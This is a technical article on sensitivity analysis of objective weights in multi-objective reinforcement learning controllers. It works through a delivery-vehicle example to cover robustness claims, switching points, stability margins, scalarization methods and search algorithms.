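# Sensitivity analysis of objective weights in multi-objective AI controllers

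## Objectives, weights and three meanings of robustness

A multi-objective controller chooses actions in pursuit of several goals that often conflict. For example, a reservoir operator wants to generate electricity and supply irrigation water without causing floods, and a self-driving car should arrive soon without hitting anyone. Engineers usually build such a controller by measuring each goal separately, multiplying each measurement by a weight that expresses the goal's importance, and adding up the results. Because they can rarely prove that one set of weights is right, they vary the weights and see what changes, which is called weight sensitivity analysis. They call the controller robust to its weights if its behaviour stays acceptable under every weighting that a reasonable person might defend.

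"Robust" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another. A few definitions and a small example show why.

### The formal problem

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total reward, where the reward is a numerical signal. The standard model for problems with several objectives is the multi-objective Markov decision process. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it by six items: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution μ over starting states, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R. Only R differs from the single-objective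 case, because it returns a list of numbers after each step, one per objective, instead of a single number.

An objective, then, is one measured quantity that the controller should do well on, with its own reward signal. A policy π is the rule by which the controller chooses actions in each situation. Following π produces a stream of reward lists r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the policy's value vector is the expected discounted sum of that stream:

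V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

With one objective, any two policies have an order. With several, policy π may do better on the first objective and π′ on the second, and the value vectors alone cannot settle which is preferable. They settle it only where there is no trade-off to make. Policy π Pareto-dominates π′ when

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one.

The value vectors that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Choosing among them takes further information, which the weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₙ) supplies: non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that fix how much each objective counts. A policy's weighted score is

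w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π).

As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, each weight is the amount that one unit of value on its objective contributes to the total. Weights are therefore exchange rates, and can't be interpreted without the units of the objectives. The survey also notes a practical advantage of this method, which is that the designer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and pass the resulting single number to any ordinary RL algorithm. This works because adding up the weighted rewards from every step gives the same result as weighting each objective's total and then adding the totals together.

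### A delivery vehicle with five policies

In this example, a delivery vehicle's controller can follow one of five policies. Each policy has illustrative scores from 0 to 100 for speed and safety. The weight on safety is w, and the weight on speed is 1 − w.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 90 − 50w |
| B | 80 | 70 | 80 − 10w |
| C | 60 | 85 | 60 + 25w |
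| D | 30 | 92 | 30 + 62w |
| E | 68 | 77 | 68 + 9w |

No policy dominates another, because speed falls and safety rises at every step in the order A, B, E, C, D. At w = 0.5, where a point of safety counts as much as a point of speed, B has the highest score, 75. At w = 0.2, one point of speed offsets the loss of four points of safety, and A has the highest score, 80, against B's 78.

The operator also requires a safety score of at least 60, which only A fails to meet. This requirement is an acceptability limit, a minimum or maximum on one objective or behaviour, stated without reference to the weights. Roijers and colleagues explain how such a constraint differs from a very heavy weight. Any policy that violates a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all the constraints, however well it does on everything else.

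So is w = 0.5 right, or w = 0.2?

### Where the weights come from

Designers mostly set objective weights by trial and error. In the reservoir example that Hayes and colleagues describe, the designer puts a large penalty on floods, a positive reward on power and a negative one on unmet irrigation demand, trains the controller and watches what it does, then changes the numbers and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and asked authors how they had arrived at their reward functions. The eight sets of authors who described their process had all written down a weighted sum and then tuned the weights, or revised the terms, until the car drove to their satisfaction. When Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error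 Reward Design*, 92% reported designing their latest reward function by trial and error.

Language models now do some of this work, though the work itself is much the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model proposes a reward function, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the function based on the result. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. According to the paper, this is probably because most of these functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

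Setting weights by hand is slow even for specialists. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Five saw the total rewards of recorded landings, and the other six also saw a score for how well their weights reproduced an expert's preferences between those landings. The first group made 50 adjustments on average and the second 44. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 20% of trials for the first group and 63% for the second. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the groups were small (the standard errors are 20 and 18 percentage points), but a 20% success rate after so many adjustments is a poor result for unaided tuning.

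A deeper problem is that the designer settled on the final weights because the behaviour looked acceptable, having tried only some of the possible weightings, so a much better trade-off may remain untried. Hayes and colleagues add that outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights (doubling the weight on power output may not double the power) and that engineers have to guess at the preferences of others, such as a government.

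How well a set of reward values or weights works also depends on the training set-up. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They ranked the functions by how well the trained agents did, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They then watched 30 experts design rewards for the task. In 53% of cases the submitted function failed to encode the task in every layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues could assess 22 of the experts for overfitting, and 15 of these had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The experts were setting rewards for four conditions of the agent, which are not strictly weights on objectives,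 but the search was of the same kind. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for an actual weight. A weight of 1 worked best at one step size of the steering procedure but dropped to 55.6% at a larger one, where a weight of 0.1 still worked well.

Knox and colleagues examined what the tuned weights in nine of the driving papers imply if taken literally. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. They also calculated the highest crash rate at which each function would still favour driving over staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The designers had found weights from which a car could learn, and presumably none of them believes those weights set the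 right penalty for a collision.

Asking people for the weights directly is also difficult. Roijers and colleagues note that stating weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find harder than choosing among actual alternatives, and that it is harder still when a committee or legislature must decide. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators want different things from a car, and the same car may need different weights in different regions. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) assumes such disagreement and offers one driving system with three weightings (balanced, comfort and safety first, speed first), but keeps the weights on collisions and on staying within the drivable area the same in all three.

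The effect of the weights varies from task to task. In simulations of human arm movement, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied the weight on distance over three orders of magnitude and found hardly any difference, as long as the reward contained no term for effort. When it did contain one, weighting effort too heavily made the task fail. In simulated encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports collision rates from 11.2% to 23.5% depending on which fixed weighting the designers used. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats drastic changes in the best policy as a core difficulty of the field. Designers can't tell in advance how sensitive their task will be, which is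 a good reason to test it.

### Three claims

A test needs a plausible range, which is the set of weight vectors the analyst considers possibly right. It also needs a measure of regret, which is how far a policy's weighted score falls below the best achievable score under the same weights. In these terms, "robust to the weights" can mean any of the following.

1. The same-policy claim: one and the same policy is best at every weighting in the plausible range.
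2. The low-regret claim: one fixed policy has low regret at every weighting in the range.
3. The limits claim: whatever policy results from a weighting in the range, it meets the acceptability limits.

The same-policy claim implies the low-regret claim, since a policy that is always best has no regret. No other implication holds among the claims, as the delivery vehicle example shows if low regret means at most 5 points.

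Suppose the analyst considers any w between 0.05 and 0.20 plausible. Policy A has the highest score at both ends of this range and, because each policy's score is a straight line in w, everywhere in between. Its regret is therefore zero throughout. An analyst who looked only at sensitivity would report a perfect result and miss that A's safety score of 40 fails the operator's one firm requirement for the vehicle.

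Now suppose w ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. B scores highest at the lower end and C at the upper end, so the best policy changes at some weighting in between, called a switching point, and the same-policy claim is false. The other two claims hold. B is never more than 4.5 points below the best score, and A, the only policy under the safety limit, cannot score highest anywhere in this range because B outscores it at both ends.

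A narrow range of weights can fail a robustness test that a wider range passes. Between 0.2 and 0.3, A starts 2 points ahead of B and finishes 2 points behind, so an operator could keep either policy throughout and lose no more than 2 points. Both therefore have very low regret, but the limits claim fails because A wins at w = 0.2 and breaches the safety limit. Between 0.3 and 1, every winner meets the safety limit, but no single policy has low regret across the range. C has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule would select it, although it still falls 9.5 points short of the winner at w = 0.3.

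Operations research makes a related distinction. *Robust Optimization of Large-Scale Systems* calls a solution "solution robust" if it stays close to optimal under all scenarios for the input data, and "model robust" if it stays almost feasible under all of them. Low regret corresponds to solution robustness. The limits claim corresponds only roughly to model robustness, which is a property of one fixed solution, whereas the limits claim covers every policy that the weights might produce. The choice of measure also matters in planning under uncertainty. *How robust is a robust policy?* applied five robustness metrics to a policy for Europe's energy transition and found that they emphasised different aspects of robustness. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions under which such metrics agree and disagree.

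### Re-scoring and retraining

"We varied the weights" can describe two different tests. In re-scoring, the analyst keeps the trained policy and recomputes its weighted score under new weights, which takes only arithmetic on a value vector the analyst already has. In retraining, the analyst trains again under the new weights and examines the resulting policy.

Suppose the engineers trained at w = 0.5 and obtained B. Re-scoring B from w = 0.1 to w = 0.9 lowers its score only from 79 to 71, but the vehicle drives the same way throughout, with a safety score of 70. Retraining at w = 0.1 yields A, with a safety score of 40, and retraining at w = 0.9 yields D, which is safe but very slow. The small change in B's score therefore doesn't show how the vehicle would behave if a customer who wants parcels sooner later asked for w = 0.1.

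Re-scoring alone supports none of the three claims. It comes closest to supporting the claim of low regret, but measuring regret also requires the best achievable score at each weighting. At w = 0.1, for instance, B scores 79 but A scores 85. The full list of policies provides the best scores in this example, but in practice they have to come from retraining or some other search. The limits question needs neither test if the operator will freeze B and never retrain, because B's safety score of 70 then answers it whatever the weights.

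Retraining also has a weakness, because the policy the algorithm finds may not be the best one for those weights. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training on several rewards at once, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises that one regardless of the weights. An analyst who retrained such a system across the whole range of weights might see the same behaviour every time and mistake a training failure for proof of the same-policy claim.

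*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) shows that the two tests can give very different results. A language model wrote reward functions for a racing game, and some of them produced poor drivers. The researchers could adjust the weights of nearly all the functions, including the poor ones, until their totals on recorded drives correlated almost perfectly with those of a good reward function. But after retraining agents on adjusted versions of two poor functions, they concluded that tuning the weights is "not always sufficient". A likely reason is that the recordings contain only what earlier policies did, and a newly trained policy may behave differently.

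## Mapping which policy each weighting selects

Comparing the weighted scores of all candidate policies at every possible weighting produces a map from weights to policies. The same-policy claim holds if the whole plausible range lies within a single policy's region of the map. The map also helps with the limits claim because it shows every policy that the range could produce.

### Regions and switching points

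In the delivery example, each policy's score is a straight line in w, so the winner can change only where two lines cross. A and B cross where 90 − 50w = 80 − 10w, which gives w = 0.25. B and C cross at w = 4/7 (about 0.571), and C and D cross at w = 30/37 (about 0.811).

| Weight on safety | Best policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | A | 90 | 40 |
| 0.25 to 0.571 | B | 80 | 70 |
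| 0.571 to 0.811 | C | 60 | 85 |
| 0.811 to 1 | D | 30 | 92 |

The limits claim therefore holds only if the plausible range stays above 0.25, because A scores highest below that value.

Maps like this have a regular structure however many objectives there are. Write f(w) for the best achievable score at weight vector w, which is the largest value of w · V(π) over all policies π. Take two weight vectors u and v and a blend of them, tu + (1 − t)v, with t between 0 and 1. For every policy π,

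(tu + (1 − t)v) · V(π) = t u · V(π) + (1 − t) v · V(π) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v).

Since this is true of every policy, it is true of the best one at the blend, so f at the blend is at most t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v). The function f is therefore convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It is also piecewise linear if some finite set of policies includes an optimal one for every weighting. Such a set exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. As Roijers and colleagues explain, some policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal once the weights are fixed. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are only |A|^|S| such policies.

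The same inequality implies that each policy's region is convex, so it is an interval with two objectives and a polygon with three. If π is best at both u and v, its score at the blend is exactly t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v), which no policy can exceed, so π is best there too. An analyst who finds one policy optimal at every corner of a straight-edged range of plausible weights therefore doesn't need to check the inside.

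Roijers and colleagues call a set of policies a convex coverage set if it includes a best policy for every weighting. In the example, this set is A, B, C and D.

### The stability margin

The stability margin is the distance from the chosen weights to the nearest switching point. At w = 0.4, where B wins, the switching points are 0.15 below and 0.171 above, so the margin is 0.15. B also wins at w = 0.5, but the margin there is only 0.071. If w could be off by 0.1 either way, an operator can rely on B at w = 0.4 but not at w = 0.5.

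With more objectives, the analyst compares the chosen policy π with each rival π′. If d = V(π) − V(π′), the two tie wherever w · d = 0, and the distance from w to that boundary is

(w · d) / ‖d − d̄‖,

where d̄ is the average of the entries of d, subtracted from each entry because the weights have to keep summing to 1. The smallest such distance over all rivals is the margin, provided the nearest point on the boundary has no negative weights. (With two objectives the formula gives √2 times the figures above, because it counts the change in both weights.)

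The margin depends on the units. If the engineers scored safety out of 1,000 instead of 100, the same trade-off would need a safety weight of 0.0625 instead of 0.4, and the margin would shrink from 0.15 to about 0.03 although the vehicle had not changed. A ratio avoids this problem. At w = 0.4, a point of safety is worth two thirds of a point of speed. The best policy changes to A if this value falls to one third, and to C if it rises to four thirds. In any units, the value would have to halve or double before B stopped being best.

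### Policies that no weighted sum selects

Policy E, with a speed of 68 and a safety score of 77, is on the Pareto front, but no weighting selects it. It outscores C only when w is below 0.5 and B only when w is above 0.632, so it never beats both at the same weighting. It comes closest at w = 4/7, where it is 1.14 points short.

No weighting selects E because, on a plot of speed against safety, it lies slightly inside the straight line from B to C, and a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a starker example with three options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49). The balanced option is Pareto-optimal and scores only 0.01 less than the other two at equal weights, but no weighting selects it. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, to keep both sets of clients happy, even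 though a site with only one mineral would be worth more at any prices.

Whether E is a real loss depends on whether the vehicle may randomise. If it tossed a coin each morning to choose between B and C, its expected scores would be 70 for speed and 77.5 for safety, which beats E on both. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums with positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise, but can miss some when policies must be deterministic. Randomising isn't always acceptable, though. Roijers and colleagues give the treatment of patients as an example, and a regulator might also object to a vehicle that is less safe on some mornings than on others. Even where randomising is acceptable, the weights can't direct a learning algorithm to the 50–50 mixture in particular, because every mixture of B and C ties at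 w = 4/7 and no mixture scores highest on its own at any weight.

A finer sweep of the weights doesn't help, because some other policy scores higher than E at every weighting. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) acknowledges this limitation and notes that linear weights are still ubiquitous because they are simple to use and easy to interpret.

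Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) can reach such policies. It starts from a reference point z that is at least as good as the best value on each objective, and selects the policy that minimises its largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)).

In the example, the best speed and best safety give z = (90, 92). E falls short by 22 on speed and 15 on safety. With a weight of 0.6 on safety, its weighted shortfalls are 8.8 and 9. Its result is the larger of these, 9, against 13.2 for B and 12 for C. E wins for all safety weights between 0.5 and 0.667. The method can select any Pareto-optimal policy that falls short on every objective. The analyst sets each weight in proportion to one divided by the policy's shortfall on that objective, which makes the weighted shortfalls equal. A rival could then do better only by having a smaller shortfall on every objective, which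 is impossible because the policy is Pareto-optimal.

Chebyshev weights, however, are not exchange rates, and they produce a different map. At a safety weight of 0.55, the weighted sum selects B, while Chebyshev selects E. The margin at 0.4 drops from 0.15 under the weighted sum to 0.1 under Chebyshev. Anyone who claims that a result is robust to the weights therefore has to say how the objectives were combined.

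Chebyshev scalarization also fits badly with ordinary RL, because it can't be applied one reward at a time. Adapting an example from Roijers and colleagues, suppose a policy earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), the reference point is (3, 3) and the weights are equal. The total, (3, 3), has no shortfall, but scoring each reward separately gives two weighted shortfalls of 1.5, which add up to 3. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used the formula anyway to choose actions during learning. On Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine balances treasure value against travel time, their method covered more of the available trade-offs than a weighted sum did. The reference point is also hard to set, because nobody knows the best achievable values before training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version of Chebyshev did best on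 strongly inward-curving fronts, but had to use a running estimate of that point.

### Finding the map without a full grid

So far the list of policies has been given. In practice each one costs a training run, and optimistic linear support is an algorithm for choosing which weightings to spend those runs on. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for learned policies:

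1. Train a policy at each extreme weighting, where one objective has all the weight, and record its value vector.
2. Find the switching points among the policies found so far. These are the "corner weights".
3. At each corner, calculate how much an undiscovered policy could improve on the best known score.
4. Train at the corner with the largest possible improvement.
5. If the new policy wins at any weighting, add it to the set, discard the corners it makes obsolete and work out the new ones.
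6. Stop when no untried corner offers an improvement above a chosen threshold.

The limit in step 3 holds because the best score is a convex function of the weight, so it can't rise above a straight line between two known best scores. In the delivery example, A is best at w = 0, with a score of 90, and D is best at w = 1, with a score of 92. A and D cross at w = 0.536, where both score 63.2. The line from 90 to 92 has a height of 91.1 there, so an undiscovered policy could score up to 27.9 points more.

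| Run | Weight on safety | Possible improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | not yet limited | A |
| 2 | 1 | not yet limited | D |
| 3 | 0.536 | 27.9 | B |
| 4 | 0.694 | 7.5 | C |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.3 | nothing new |
| 6 | 0.811 | 2.7 | nothing new |
| 7 | 0.571 | 0.97 | nothing new |

Seven runs give the exact map, and an operator who doesn't mind a one-point difference could stop after six. A grid in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs and locates each switching point only to within 0.1. The algorithm only needs to test the corners because the best known score is a straight line between neighbouring corners. The true best score is convex, so its gap above that line is also convex and is largest at one of the two corners. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a search of this kind ends after finitely many runs with a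 complete convex coverage set, provided every run returns an optimal policy.

That condition is hard to meet with learned policies. Suppose run 4 had failed and returned D instead of C. The algorithm would have recorded no new policy at 0.694, tried the one remaining corner at 0.25, and stopped without finding C. B's region would then appear to extend to 0.694, and the margin at w = 0.5 would appear to be 0.194 instead of 0.071. If the recorded value vectors are accurate, a missing policy can only make the other regions, and hence the margins, look larger than they are.

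If the planning method's error has a known limit, the algorithm can still bound the resulting loss. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek use this in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs* to obtain a bounded approximation for all weightings. Mossalam and colleagues point out that deep RL has no such limit. They calculate the possible improvement as if all earlier runs had been optimal, and use it only to decide which weighting to try next. To save time, they also start each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weighting. This worked better when they reset the last layer than when they copied the whole network, and copying a network that was already optimal made the errors markedly worse.

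Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained policies to reroute power in a simulated electricity grid with five substations. The objectives were to keep lines below capacity, stay close to the standard layout, and switch rarely. They used optimistic linear support with a fixed number of runs instead of its stopping rule, and it approximated the Pareto front better than random weightings did. They then picked the policy that kept the grid running longest, a criterion separate from the rewards. They report that this policy was 30% more successful than the usual single-objective policy at preventing failure when lines went down. Some of that advantage may come from having several policies to pick from.

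### Sweeping a grid

The more common approach is to train one policy at each point of an evenly spaced grid. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used steps of 0.1 and ten random seeds. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal solutions, the 11 weightings produced only two of them under a weighted sum, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. The front in this task curves inward, so no weighted sum selects the eight solutions in between, as with E. Based on the two value vectors, the policy should switch at a weight of about 0.30 on treasure. An analyst could correctly report that the controller is insensitive to any weight between 0.4 and 1 without revealing that eight intermediate trade-offs were available. Chebyshev scalarization found only one more solution. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without any weights,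 found nine.

An evenly spaced grid of weights can miss most solutions even when each is optimal at some weighting. In *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé changed the treasure values so that all ten solutions were optimal at some weighting. One policy was optimal over a large part of the weight space, and the others only in narrow strips. They proposed a halving search that trains at both ends of an interval and, if the policies differ, trains at the midpoint and repeats on each half. Under Chebyshev scalarization, their map had no clean intervals, and most policies were scattered across the weights.

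*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) reports an older sweep, with public numbers, of a controller that defends a computer network. The controller has two objectives. The defence return penalises intrusions, disruption of a key server and the rebuilding of machines, and the access return counts the services that ordinary users can reach. The researchers trained a policy at each of 11 weightings, which took about four hours per policy, and evaluated each one 1,000 times. The table gives the paper's mean returns, assuming they are listed in order of weighting. For the last column, this report re-scores all 11 policies at each weighting and gives the training weight of the highest-scoring policy.

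| Weight on access | Defence return | Access return | Winner's training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 | 1 |

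O'Driscoll and colleagues describe a cluster of similar policies up to an access weight of 0.2, then a roughly linear trade-off up to 0.6, then a collapse in defence for little extra access. The figures match this description. Between weights of 0 and 0.6, each extra point of access lowers defence by about 0.2 points, and between 0.6 and 1 it lowers defence by about 5. This is useful to a designer, and most would probably choose a weight near 0.6.

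The sweep doesn't reliably show which policy is best at each weighting, though. Only five of the 11 policies score highest at the weighting they were trained for. At equal weights, the policy trained for equal weights scores 1,394, while the one trained at 0.6 scores 1,829. The policies trained at 0.1 and 0.4 are each worse than a neighbour on both objectives, which can't happen if training succeeds. Access also falls as its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4, which shouldn't happen either. Evaluation noise may explain some of this, since the access measure is noisy by design. The listed returns also appear to be plain totals, whereas training discounted later rewards. But a gap of over 400 points at equal weights looks more like a training problem.

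Re-scoring every policy at every weighting takes almost no compute and should be part of any sweep. It exposes a failed run when another run found a policy that scores higher at the failed run's weighting, but it can't expose a failure that all the runs share.

Some systems can change the weights without retraining. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a recommender at Pinterest that learns one value function per objective and combines them with an adjustable weight only when it serves a user. The engineers can try a range of weights on recorded data, discard the dominated policies and send a few of the rest to live tests. However, every point on the map depends on the same learned value functions, so an error in them can distort the whole map.

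### More objectives and imperfect measurements

Noise in the value vectors moves the switching points even when training goes well. The selection switches between B and C at w = 0.571 because C gives up 20 points of speed for 15 of safety. If the analyst measured C's safety as 82 instead of 85, the switching point would be 0.625, so an error of three points would nearly double the apparent margin at w = 0.5. The effect is larger when two policies have similar value vectors, because their lines then cross at a shallow angle. A margin should therefore come with an error estimate, for instance from repeating the calculation with several training seeds.

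Mapping the weightings takes many more training runs as objectives are added. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. At the four hours per policy of the cyber-defence study, the five-objective grid would take one machine 167 days. Many of the runs would also be redundant. In a three-objective task, Shah and Jeewa trained at 64 weightings and obtained only 12 to 14 distinct solutions with a weighted sum (their text and table differ slightly). Searching by halving also needs more runs, since splitting a region takes one new run with two objectives, 5 with three and 19 with four. Optimistic linear support uses runs more efficiently, but the number of corners also grows with the number of policies and objectives. On a Deep Sea Treasure benchmark with only two objectives, *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022)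 needed 13 iterations to learn the complete convex coverage set. With five or more objectives, most teams will have to sample the weightings, and they can easily miss a policy with a small region.

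## Choosing the range of weights and how to test it

The map of weightings shows where the best policy changes, and the plausible range determines which of those changes matter. Almost any controller looks robust if the range is narrow enough. The lecture notes *Decision Making Methods* (2019) quote the econometrician Edward Leamer, who wanted a range of assumptions "wide enough to be credible" and a resulting range of conclusions "narrow enough to be useful". Analysts should therefore fix the range before they see which policies are best within it, even if choosing it is partly a value judgement.

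### Writing the range down

Most ranges take one of the forms below, shown for the delivery vehicle. As before, w is the weight on safety.

| Form | Example | Values of w | Winning policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | The weight on safety is 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | B |
| Bounds on a ratio | A point of safety is worth half a point to two points of speed | 0.333 to 0.667 | B, C |
| Ranking | A point of safety is worth at least a point of speed | 0.5 to 1 | B, C, D |
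| Stakeholders' weightings | Customers want 0.2, residents want 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 | A, C |

A ranking is the easiest of these to obtain because nobody has to state a number, but it still allows very different weights. With five objectives, a complete ranking leaves only 1/120 of all weight vectors, yet that region stretches from equal weights to all the weight on the top objective. For the vehicle, it includes D, which has a speed score of 30.

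When the weights come from stakeholders, the analyst has to decide whether to test only each group's own weighting or also the compromises between them. A ranks first under the customers' weights and C under the residents'. If the range includes every weighting in between, B ranks first in 64% of it. Testing the two original weightings is enough if the operator will adopt one group's view, but a negotiated weighting could fall anywhere between them.

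Intervals need some care with three or more objectives because the weights have to sum to 1. Suppose the intervals are 0.2 to 0.4 for speed, 0.5 to 0.7 for safety and 0.2 to 0.4 for comfort. The weights for speed and comfort add up to at least 0.4, so the weight for safety can never exceed 0.6, and the upper half of its interval can't be used.

Engineers can also base the range on weights they already use under different conditions. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with hand-set weights of 1.5 on tracking the commanded velocity and 1.0 on stability. The weight on smoothness was 0.1 on flat and wavy ground and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. When the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the smoothness weight rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and the other two fall slightly even though their unscaled values stay the same. A range of scaled weights that covers both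 settings therefore has to let all three vary.

### Units and normalisation

In the example, B is best throughout the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. Now suppose the engineers halve every safety score, so that A has 20 and B has 35. Their weighted scores become 90 − 70w and 80 − 45w, which cross at w = 0.4 instead of 0.25. The vehicle and the interval haven't changed, but A is now best in the lower half of the interval. To keep its original meaning, the interval would have to become 0.46 to 0.67.

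Expressing the range as an exchange rate avoids this problem, as it does for the stability margin. Under the original interval, one point of safety on the 100-point scale is worth 0.43 to 1 point of speed, and anyone who rescales the scores can convert that range to match. Physical units are better still, because people can argue about how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one near miss.

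A common alternative is to normalise the objectives, putting them all on the same scale. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) compares a weighted sum of different units to "adding apples and oranges", and several of the methods it surveys first convert the scores to relative values. But normalising in this way makes the exchange rate between objectives depend on which options are being compared.

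If the engineers rescale each objective so that the worst policy on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1, deleting a losing policy can change the winner even when the nominal weights stay the same. With all five policies on the list, speed runs from 30 to 90 and safety from 40 to 92. At equal weights, one original point of safety is then worth 60/52, or 1.15, points of speed, and B wins. If the engineers first delete A for failing the safety limit, speed runs from 30 to 80 and safety from 70 to 92. One point of safety is then worth 50/22, or 2.27, points of speed, and C wins.

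Adding an option can also change which option wins. Triantaphyllou and colleagues reproduce an example by Belton and Gear with three options and three equally weighted criteria, in which the method divides each score by the total for its criterion. The second option wins by 0.47 to 0.45, but when an exact copy of it is added, the first option wins by 0.37 to 0.29. Dividing by the largest score for each criterion instead prevents this reversal. Thomas Saaty, who devised the original method, objected that nobody should list identical options, but Triantaphyllou and Mann found similar contradictions with options that differed.

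For a controller, engineers can fix the two ends of each scale in advance, for instance at the legal minimum and a stated target, and keep them there when the list of policies changes. Another difficulty is that some training code rescales each reward by a running estimate of its size, so the exchange rate between objectives drifts during training while the weights in the settings file stay the same.

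### Changing one weight at a time

The simplest test is to change one weight and check whether the best policy changes. The analyst keeps the other weights fixed, then divides every weight by the new total, which preserves the ratios among the others.

Triantaphyllou and Sanchez (1997), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multicriteria Decision-Making Methods*, turned this test into a way of finding the "critical criterion", the one whose weight needs the smallest change to reverse a ranking. The calculation for a weighted sum is short. Let g be the lead of policy π over a rival π′, and let dₖ be π's advantage on objective k, which is negative if π does worse there. The two policies tie when weight k changes by

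−g / dₖ,

or, as a fraction of the original weight, by −g / (wₖdₖ). A weight can't fall below zero, so some of these changes are impossible.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has a third objective, comfort, on which all five policies score the same, and the weights are 0.3 on speed, 0.2 on safety and 0.5 on comfort. B wins, with a lead of 3 points over A. Since B's safety score is 30 points higher than A's, cutting the safety weight by 3/30 = 0.1 produces a tie. The next smallest change is a cut of 0.15 to the speed weight, which brings C level with B. Comfort has the largest weight, but no change to it can alter the winner, because the policies don't differ on comfort. Safety, with the smallest weight, is the critical criterion. (Relative to the original weights, the cuts to safety and speed are both 50%, so the analyst should say whether "smallest" is absolute or relative.)

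This follows from the formula. For any pair of policies, the lead g is the same whichever weight the analyst changes, so the relative change needed to close it is smallest where wₖ times the difference in scores is largest. A heavy weight on an objective where the policies barely differ can therefore change a lot without altering which policy leads.

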